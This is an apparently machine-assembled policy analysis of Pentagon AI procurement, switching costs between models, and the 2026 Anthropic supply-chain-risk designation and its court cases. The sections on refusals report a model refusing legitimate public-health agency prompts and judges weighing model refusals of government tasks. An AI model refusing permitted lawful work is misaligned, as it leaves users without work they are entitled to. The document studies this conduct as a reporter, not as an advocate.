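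Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, proposed a law that would also cover those systems. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Pentagon to hold a competition for each purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models (large AI models with many uses). The government would keep exclusive rights to its data. Officials would have to reduce barriers for small companies and give priority to technology that works across several clouds, unless that was infeasible or dangerous to national security. Representative Sara Jacobs introduced a matching bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025).

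The bill's duty to compete applies to purchases from cloud, data and model suppliers of any size. The bill uses a threshold of $50 million or more in Pentagon contracts to define a "covered provider", a term that appears only in a ban on using government data to train such a company's commercial products without permission. Summaries often apply the threshold to the whole bill. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, attaches it to the duty to compete.

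The difference between a contract's ceiling and the money committed could decide whether the bill reached the newer developers. The text counts contracts "totaling at least $50,000,000" in a year but doesn't specify which figure to use. The ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 award was four times the threshold, but the money committed at signing was 4% of the threshold. A threshold that applied to the whole bill would have invited years of argument over which figure to count.

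### The defence bills for 2026 and 2027

Senator Elizabeth Warren has used Congress's annual defence policy law to advance parts of the bill. The law for 2026 took up only the mildest part. It requires the Pentagon to report on competition between AI and cloud suppliers, barriers to new companies and the effects of concentration, according to a December 2025 announcement from her office. It does not require a competition for every purchase.

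The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026. Section 1637 of its bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is stronger in most respects than the Warren–Schmitt bill it came from.

| | Warren–Schmitt bill, 2025 | Section 1637, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that need competition | Cloud, data infrastructure and foundation models | The same, plus AI applications and advanced computing |
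| $50 million threshold | Only for the ban on training with government data | None |
| Technology to favour | Works across several clouds | Works across several suppliers of any kind, including model developers |
| Moving to another supplier | No specific duty | The Pentagon must be able to move without unreasonable barriers |
| Suppliers' own subcontractors | Not covered | Suppliers must choose them by the same competitive process |
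| Public report on the AI market | Every year from January 2027 | Every year from January 2028 |

The rule on subcontractors could change the market most, because it would cover purchases made through integrators. Palantir would have to hold a competition to choose a model for Maven, which it can now pick itself. This would not always change the result. Anthropic would have won any competition for immediate use on classified networks while Claude was the only frontier model there. But if competitions had been required, Google and OpenAI would have known that there was work to win if they got their models approved.

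Two other sections of the bill would produce useful numbers. Section 1643 would require the Pentagon to tell congressional committees each year, starting by April 2027, what share of GenAI.mil sessions used each model. The committees could then work out the effective number of suppliers on the portal, though only for unclassified work. Section 1644 would require a forecast of the Pentagon's demand for AI, including the computing power it expects to use. Publishing the forecast might attract more developers than a competition rule would, but under the bill only Congress would receive it.

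House members seem to have put more weight on speed. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the same law listed an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The two aims can conflict, but faster deployment also helps a second supplier if the framework is open to every developer.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December that draws on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The House version bears the same date and is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Whether section 1637 survived the negotiations is unconfirmed, so its terms can be treated only as a Senate committee's proposal. There is some reason to doubt that it survived, since Congress accepted a report on competition the previous year but left out the duty to compete.

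### The case against a mandate

Section 1637 covers a very wide range of purchases because it defines an AI application as any software or hardware product, device or service that uses AI. That now includes most office software and a good deal of equipment. The section sets no minimum value, so on its face even renewing a small subscription would require a competitive process. But it doesn't define that process, and officials writing the detailed rules could accept something as simple as comparing three approved products.

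For small orders, a formal contest can easily cost more than it saves. If competition lowers the price by a fraction s and the contest costs K to run, holding one saves money only on orders larger than K/s. With a saving of 10% and a cost of $300,000 in staff time and testing, the break-even order is $3 million. The break-even is higher if users have to wait for a tool they need.

Delay is the most serious objection. A company that loses a competition for an ordinary contract can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. A timely protest usually stops the work in the meantime. A hundred days is about as long as newer suppliers say they have waited for security approval, and long enough for the leading model to change several times. The lawsuit over the Pentagon's first big cloud contract lasted far longer. If the Pentagon suddenly lost a supplier, it would need a replacement at once.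 Existing law has an exception for urgent needs, but section 1637 doesn't mention it, and lawyers could dispute whether the exception still applied.

Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. In May 2025 the Warren–Schmitt bill gave priority to technology that worked across several clouds. Thirteen months later the Senate committee had changed this to technology that works across several suppliers, presumably because a buyer can be locked into a model as well as a cloud. The committee's wording could be obsolete before it takes effect. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the regulations implementing some procurement provisions take two to four years, or longer.

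Other parts of the same bill would make entry harder. Section 1634 would require large AI contractors to submit security information with every bid, covering thefts of models and worrying model behaviour, and to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. Another provision would lower the contract value at which suppliers face foreign-ownership checks from $5 million to $500,000, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Both have sensible security aims. But a company with a $1 million contract would bear the cost of a check it now avoids, even though section 1637 required officials to lower barriers for such companies.

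Supporters of a mandate can point out that the Pentagon already had the legal power to bring in more developers before February 2026 but still came to depend on one. It then signed eight agreements in nine weeks without any new law. This suggests that the lack of a reason to act held officials back more than the rules did, and a mandate would give them a reason before the next crisis.

A narrower law could promote competition with less delay to purchases. It could require approved suppliers to compete for orders above a few million dollars, and require an office to give written reasons when it buys from only one. Emergency contracts could be awarded without competition but expire after six months, so that they didn't become permanent. The duties to let the Pentagon move its data and to report each supplier's share of the work are worth having regardless, because neither delays a purchase.

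## Making one model replaceable by another

Portability is how easily a task, with its data, prompts and tests, can move from one model to another. In March 2026, people who knew the Pentagon's classified networks disagreed widely about how portable the Pentagon's work on Claude was. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was simple to take out one model and install another. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026).

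Installing a new model can take minutes, but engineers then have to rebuild whatever depended on the old one, and officials have to approve the result.

### What ties a system to one model

Anthropic met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, so Claude became hard to remove in little more than a year.

| Tie | Why it is hard to move |
|---|---|
| Prompts and agent code | Engineers word instructions to suit one model, and another may follow them differently |
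| Connections to tools | Developers use different formats for letting a model search a database or run a program |
| Fine-tuning on government data | The extra training changes one model and can't be copied into another |
| Test suites | Tests written around the old model's answers favour that model |
| User habits | People learn which questions work and which answers need checking |
| Security approvals | An authorisation covers a particular system, so a replacement may need a new one |
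| Integrator contracts | The integrator may own the software that calls the model and decide when to change it |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the customer's own work. An agency that switches models can reuse the examples if it has kept them, but it has to pay for the training again, and the new model may learn different things from them.

Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ordinary software that Claude Code wrote keeps working without Claude, but a prompt that Claude had to process each time needs another model and probably new wording. Palantir therefore had to rebuild only parts of Maven.

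A buyer can also become more dependent on a supplier after deciding to leave it. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows.

Reluctance to leave a supplier doesn't prove lock-in. Many of the people Reuters interviewed thought Claude was the best model. In February, a Pentagon official similarly conceded to Axios that the other companies were "just behind" on specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). If a customer stays because the supplier's model is better, the remedy is a better rival. Portability helps only with the reluctance that would remain if the two models were equally good.

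### When switching pays

Let S be the full cost of switching suppliers, including lost working time. A buyer that considers only costs and benefits will switch if it expects to gain more than S. S therefore limits hold-up. The current supplier can charge up to S more than an equally good rival, or demand other terms that the buyer would pay up to S to avoid.

The gain depends on how long the new model stays ahead. If a better model is worth g a month to an office and its lead lasts m months, switching pays when

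g × m > S

Suppose a better model would be worth an extra $500,000 a month (g) to an office and would keep its lead for three months. The gain from switching is $1.5 million, so an office with a switching cost (S) of $2 million should keep its current model, even if some other model is always better. If the office can reduce S to $500,000, it should switch. By this rule, an office with a high S gets little benefit from having several suppliers, and a low S is worth more when the lead changes more often.

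Here is what S might look like for a tool with 1,000 users. The hours are hypothetical, and each costs $100.

| Cost | Time needed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting software | 1,000 hours | $100,000 |
| Rewriting and testing 300 prompts | 4 hours each | $120,000 |
| Security approval | 3,000 hours | $300,000 |
| Retraining 1,000 users | 10 hours each | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $1,520,000 |

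If the buyer looks one year ahead, the current supplier could charge about $127 more per user per month than an equally good rival. Two-thirds of S comes from retraining people, and that part grows with every new user. In an office with ten analysts and hundreds of agents, nearly all of the cost would come from prompts and approval instead.

A high switching cost does not always protect the supplier. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published before the break with Anthropic, quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" the military from Claude, and that the Pentagon would make Anthropic pay for that. A buyer can still leave if it is angry enough to accept the switching cost and powerful enough to hurt the supplier's other business.

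Buyers have to pay part of S even when they are happy with their supplier, because developers retire old models. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of technology interviews, reports that Palantir's Sankar made this point in April 2025, noting that the original GPT-4 was already gone. Moving to the same developer's next version is usually easier than moving to a rival, but buyers still have to check the prompts and rerun the tests. An agency that pays for portability will therefore use it regularly, even if it never has a dispute with a developer.

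### One interface for every model

The usual technical remedy is a gateway, a piece of software that sits between the applications and the models. It works as follows:

1. An application sends its request to the gateway in a standard format.
2. The gateway checks what the user may see and looks up which model handles this task.
3. It translates the request into that model's format and sends it.
4. It translates the answer back, and records the prompt and the version of the model that answered.

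An administrator can then replace the model used for a task by changing one setting. The gateway can also send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or switch to a backup when the main model stops responding.

In the April 2025 interview, Sankar said Palantir had run several models from the start, with tools for comparing them and moving work between them. Yet in March 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that "our products are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Karp was presumably talking about the classified military products. For those products, a gateway was of little use to the Pentagon while Claude was the only frontier model officials had approved to run behind it.

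That had changed by October. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to Sankar, the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. Application developers chose which to use.

A gateway removes the first cost in the example above, which is less than 7% of the total, but it can't make two models respond to a prompt the same way. It also works best with features that every model has. If one model can read much longer documents than the others, an office must give up that advantage or build a tool that works only with that model.

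The gateway can also become hard to replace. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's remark that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Each system that moves into Maven gives its users a wider choice of models and makes the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir. Sankar attributes Palantir's commercial growth to the ability to switch between models. The company has good commercial reasons to make models interchangeable, but none to make Maven interchangeable with a competitor's product.

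The Pentagon could limit this dependence by owning the interface specification, so that another company could build a gateway that works with the same applications. The Pentagon could also run the gateway itself, if it had the engineers.

### Owning the data, prompts and tests

A buyer that owns its prompts can give them to a new supplier. To be sure of that, it has to settle several things in the contract:

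- The government owns its data, the prompts and agent instructions written for it, the records of past answers and the tests.
- The supplier hands over up-to-date copies at regular intervals, in a format that other companies' software can open.
- Government staff periodically try to rebuild one task on another model using only those copies.

The last of these is easy to leave out but probably matters most, because an agency may not discover until the rebuild that a prompt refers to an undocumented database, or that half the instructions are in the integrator's own code.

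The buyer should settle these terms before anyone starts using the product, as with the one-dollar offers. Afterwards, the supplier can charge for them, up to roughly what they would save the buyer.

Congress took a small step in this direction in section 6602 of the intelligence authorisation for 2026, part of that year's defence policy law. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, explains that the section directs the intelligence community to write standard contract clauses that agencies can copy. The clauses should "address technical data rights", reduce dependence on proprietary information and prioritise interoperability (the ability of different suppliers' systems to work together), but the section does not require agencies to use them.

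Standard clauses still have some value because an official who wants these rights no longer has to draft them from scratch. They are less useful when the official is in a hurry, because a supplier that dislikes a clause can offer to start next week without it. An official who accepts gets a working tool now and leaves the switching cost to a successor. A stronger rule would require agencies to include the clauses by default and explain any omission in writing. Section 6602 also covers only the intelligence community, which leaves out much of the Pentagon. The Warren–Schmitt bill would have gone further by giving the government exclusive rights to its data.

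Section 1654 of the same law is stricter. It bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service, partly because Congress feared that a contractor could shut it off. Toh points out that Congress set no such limit for surveillance and targeting, where the military already licenses Maven from Palantir.

The law also made it harder to notice when a supplier is charging for lock-in. It requires suppliers to certify their cost data only on contracts above $10 million, up from $2 million, and exempts "nontraditional defense contractors", a group that includes many technology firms. Certified costs are most useful when a buyer has no rival's price for comparison. An agency with a high S and no cost data can't easily tell whether a price increase pays for chips or exploits the agency's inability to leave.

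### The same tests for every model

Before an office switches, it needs to know whether the new model can do the work. Published benchmarks won't tell it, because they don't contain its tasks. A shared mission test would work like this:

1. Users collect real tasks, and experts agree on acceptable answers.
2. The agency keeps the tasks away from developers, who could otherwise train their models on them.
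3. Testers run every model on every task, several times each.
4. Experts score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and count dangerous mistakes separately from minor ones.
5. Testers repeat the exercise with each new version.

Repeated runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same question. One contractor complained to Reuters in March that Grok often did this, a fault that a single run would not reveal.

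A test needs many tasks to distinguish between models of similar accuracy. If one model gets 90% of tasks right and another 93%, a test with 100 tasks can't reliably tell them apart. Each model must be tested on about 660 tasks before a three-point gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error, treating the two sets of results as independent. Rare failures take even more tasks to measure, because a model that makes no dangerous mistakes in n tasks could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. Making none in 300 tasks therefore rules out a rate above roughly 1%, which might be good enough for summarising reports but not for checking a list of targets.

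Section 6602 gives intelligence agencies a legal reason to do some of this work by requiring their heads to track how well the agencies' AI performs. Section 6603 adds a duty to develop testing standards for models that are widely available to the public. Neither section makes it much easier to switch models unless agencies run the same tests on rival models and share the results.

Two models with equal scores are not necessarily interchangeable, because they can fail on different tasks. Suppose each model gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right, and only 10 of the 50 tasks each one fails are the same. After a switch, the new model will fail on 40 tasks that the old one handled correctly. Users who have learned to check the old model's weak spots may miss these new failures.

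Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, studies automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines. She told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of it early in the move off Claude. The most skilled users may be the most exposed, because they had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best. An agency could reduce the risk by giving users a short list of tasks on which the new model does worse than the old one, but it would first need to run the same tests on both.

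### Running two models side by side

Because tests use past tasks and an agency's work changes, the agency can also run the old and new models in parallel, sending live requests to both for a while. Users see only the old model's answers, and reviewers look at the cases where the two disagree. Once the new model does well enough, the agency gives it to a small group of users and then to everyone, keeping the old one available in case something goes wrong.

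Reviewing the differences between the two models' answers takes the most work. If an office makes 10,000 requests a day, the answers differ in substance on 8% of them, and each case takes five minutes to judge, reviewers would have about 67 hours of work a day. Most offices would have to review a sample in which the most dangerous kinds of request are well represented. Running both models at the same time also requires more computing capacity, which is scarce on classified networks.

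Running two models in parallel works better when they answer questions than when they take actions. Two models can summarise the same report without interfering with each other, but two agents can't both send the same order for spare parts. The agency has to give the second agent a simulated system, and the comparison is only as good as the simulation. This was less of a problem with Claude, which Kahn said the Pentagon used more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. Future migrations will be harder if agents do more of the work.

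The old model also has to remain available so that the agency can compare it with the new one. An agency that loses its supplier overnight can't do this, which is another reason to put a long notice period in the contract.

### Models the government can keep

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't change or retire the government's copy, so prompts and tests that work today will still work next year.

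Keeping a copy of an open model is the only remedy that still helps if every proprietary developer refuses the government's terms. But the copy falls behind newer models, and the government needs staff who can operate it and fix its faults. Officials still have to approve the system, and offices moving to it from a proprietary model have to rewrite their prompts, as with any change of model.

US agencies aren't free to use the best open model either. According to Toh, the 2026 defence policy law prohibits intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They depend on developers such as NVIDIA to keep publishing new models, which those companies do for their own commercial reasons and could stop doing.

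An open model is therefore a sensible fallback for tasks where an agency could tolerate somewhat lower quality for a few months. The agency should identify those tasks by testing the open model on them before it needs the fallback.

### The move off Claude

The Pentagon's 2026 migration is the best available natural experiment, meaning an event that nobody designed as a test but that lets outsiders compare before and after. At the start, Claude was the only model from the original GenAI.mil partners that was also part of classified workflows, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Pentagon used it mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026).

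PBS reported that after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms of use, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude because military platforms already contained the technology. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders suddenly realising how indispensable Anthropic was and what they risked if they lost access.

MeriTalk reported that Michael expected minimal disruption because the department was already adopting alternatives. But users told Reuters in March that the change was already slowing them down. Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and developers expected to lose agents they had built to sift through data.

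Some groups stopped using Claude much faster than others. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that on 20 March, two weeks after the removal order, a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not be using Claude in Maven. But according to a Washington Post account summarised by McNamee, Maven still relied on Claude for operations against Iran in the early days of the dispute, and the military planned to keep using it until a replacement was ready. The Marine Corps and the commanders fighting in Iran had the same supplier and integrator but presumably very different switching costs.

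The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on 8 June, about three months after the order, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, including all the Maven and Palantir work, which had moved "months ago". He said the rest would move by the end of the month. If "months" means at least two, the Maven work moved within about four months of the order.

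That is much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had warned of, possibly because Palantir could put new models into a system that officials had already approved, which needs less review than a new system. Maven's central position may also have helped, because once Palantir had rebuilt its part, everyone who used Claude through Maven could switch together, whereas offices with their own tools had to do the work separately. The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, which worries Toh and Mullins, therefore probably made it easier to end its dependence on Anthropic.

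How well the migration went is much harder to judge than how long it took.

| Question | Account from officials and Palantir | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How much had moved by September? | About 90%, including all of Maven (Vincent) | Michael did not say whether this counted systems, users or requests |
| Are the new models as good? | Maven's users like the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent) | In March, staff and contractors rated Claude above its rivals (Air Force Times) |
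| Did operations suffer? | No operational impact (Stan) | Some staff did Claude's former work by hand in March (Air Force Times) |
| Is the replacement adequate? | The change has "been great" (Vincent) | In late October this was still unclear to Toh and Mullins |

Michael and Palantir both had reasons to call the migration a success. The users who complained had reasons to prefer a tool they knew, and they spoke in the first weeks, when any change is most annoying. Their complaints are good evidence that switching was disruptive in March, but weak evidence of whether it was still disruptive in September.

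No independent performance data are public, so nobody outside the government can compare accuracy, speed or dangerous mistakes on the same classified tasks before and after the change. The preference for ChatGPT is also hard to interpret, because Michael was talking about its newer versions. If the Pentagon had stopped installing new versions of Claude by then, users were comparing a recent model with an old one, and their preference would reflect several months of general progress in AI as well as any difference between the companies.

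The migration doesn't show how large S is either. The Pentagon hasn't published how many hours its staff spent on it or what it paid Palantir, if anything, for the rebuilding. The defence secretary ordered the change, so offices had to make it whether or not their own gain exceeded their cost.

The Pentagon could still answer some of these questions. If it kept records of Claude's answers, it could give the same tasks to the new models and have experts grade both sets of answers without knowing which model produced them. It could publish the number of tasks and the error rates without revealing the tasks.

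Those records would also be useful if the courts restore Anthropic's eligibility. In March, officials and contractors were already debating whether to commit fully to another developer or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. An office that kept its old prompts and tests, which cost very little to store, could add Claude as a second source without starting again.

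## How a supplier is excluded

The Pentagon can stop buying from an AI developer when a contract ends, and neither side in the Anthropic dispute denies that. In March 2026 it went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. One federal court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second. The outcome affects how much any AI developer would risk by refusing a term in a military contract.

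### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's usage terms were looser for military customers than for commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then gave it one of the July 2025 awards.

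In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

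Amodei gave a different reason for each. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records about a person that no analyst has time to combine. A model could combine them for millions of people, and a promise to obey the law would not rule that out.

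The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He worried that a commander under attack couldn't wait for a call.

In a second incident, which made matters worse, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record, described by Bot Mutiny, identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection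 to that use.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which was true, but none of them yet had a frontier model running on its classified networks.

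### What OpenAI and Google accepted

The published part of OpenAI's agreement for classified networks allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore depends on the government's own rules, while Anthropic's applied regardless of them. OpenAI later added limits on domestic surveillance.

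In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, which is a reason to discount his judgement somewhat. But OpenAI's wording on weapons does give the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's did.

Less is public about Google. Its agreement permits "lawful operational use", but outsiders can't tell whether it obtained any limits like OpenAI's.

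A model's training can limit its use, as contract terms do, by making it refuse some requests. The Pentagon has asked for "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should rarely decline requests. A developer could sign an "all lawful uses" clause and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests. Such refusals happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

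Some refusals stop a disease researcher from doing legitimate work, but others stop a user from breaking the law or making a mistake, so a refusal rate of zero would not be ideal. An agency would learn more by measuring refusals of lawful and unlawful tasks separately.

### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon relied on two similar laws, and the differences between them decided the two court cases. The table draws on the California order and on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

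| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | A 2018 law for federal agencies generally |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
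| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Reach | Products and services for national security systems, including those from subcontractors | The agency's contracts for information technology, and subcontractors' work under them |
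| Court review | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, if the supplier files within 60 days |

Section 3252 protects suppliers through checks inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. As the D.C. Circuit describes it, section 4713 relies more on the supplier's right to respond.

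Neither statute allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from all dealings with a supplier. A contractor can't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, but it can still use Claude in its work for a hospital or a bank. Hegseth had announced a total ban in a February post, but the government later conceded in the California case that no statute supported that part of the post.

Many companies did not wait for a court to clarify the rule. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. The Air Force gave contractors an order about Anthropic and then reversed it.

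### Milder ways to drop a supplier

Before the deadline, Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* listed the consequences people expected if Anthropic refused: cancelling its contract, compelling it under the Defense Production Act, or the "nuclear option" of designation. The Pentagon also had options between cancellation and designation.

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness for the buyer |
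|---|---|---|
| Let the contract expire | Ends direct purchases | Integrators can keep using the model |
| End the contract early | Stops direct purchases sooner | Has the same gap |
| Put a clause in integrators' contracts | Limits them to models whose developers accept stated terms | Existing contracts need renegotiating |
| Suspend or debar the company | Bars it from federal contracts | Needs grounds such as misconduct, and has exceptions for subcontractors |
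| Designate it a supply-chain risk | Bars it from the agency's systems and contractors' work on them | Needs the findings set out in the statute |

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the oral argument in May that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. The legal blog Notice & Comment likewise contrasted designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

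This argument leaves out Palantir's role. Refusing to renew Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from Maven. The government told the California court that its ordinary powers were inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The judge replied that this concern did not appear in Michael's memo, and that debarment rules already restrict subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and that exemption might well cover some uses of Claude.

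The Pentagon could have closed the gap with a clause in Palantir's contract, without labelling anyone a security risk. It might have had to pay Palantir to accept the clause, and negotiating the same change with hundreds of contractors would have taken months. Designation is quicker because one decision covers every contractor. That speed may have had little value, since the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude and used it in operations during that time.

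### California: the designation was retaliation

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The case covered three actions: Trump's order to every federal agency, Hegseth's post about contractors and the designation under section 3252.

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. In her reading, the statute covers covert acts such as hacking or hiding malicious code, and an open disagreement about contract terms is neither covert nor an attack. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not access it or see the prompts. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the military-specific limits.

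The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk that a future version might behave differently. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model, and said that its real concern was trust.

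The paperwork was also weak. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment, a task the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence, while he was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the letters to Congress left out the explanation the statute requires. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

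The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The court rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. It also ruled against Anthropic on claims involving several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

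Her ruling limits how the Pentagon can exclude a supplier, but does not require it to buy Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Lin also noted that, a few days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. The two threats are less contradictory than she suggested, because a buyer can consider a product essential and its supplier unreliable at the same time. That combination is roughly what makes dependence on one supplier dangerous. However, a buyer who really expected sabotage would have little reason to force the supplier to keep providing software.

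### Washington: intent does not matter

The D.C. Circuit had shown some sympathy for the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

The government argued that Lin's ruling had no bearing on the appeal because the two designations rested on different powers and procedures (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). The appeals court agreed, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

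Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision largely on the ordinary meanings of two words in section 4713. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association, quotes the definitions: to "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function is "to decline to grant or allow" it.

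With those meanings, the rest of the argument takes only a few steps:

1. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company chooses, so it "manipulates" the design of the product.
2. That training can lead Claude to turn down a task, so it can "deny" a function to the user.
3. The statute covers "any person", so the supplier doesn't have to be an enemy.
4. A risk is enough, and the government does not have to wait for a refusal during an operation.

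The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic had replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that each new version of Claude involves new training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. This reasoning weakens the duty to consider less intrusive measures, because an official who wants to act quickly can nearly always say that a narrower measure would take longer to design.

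Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", read alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

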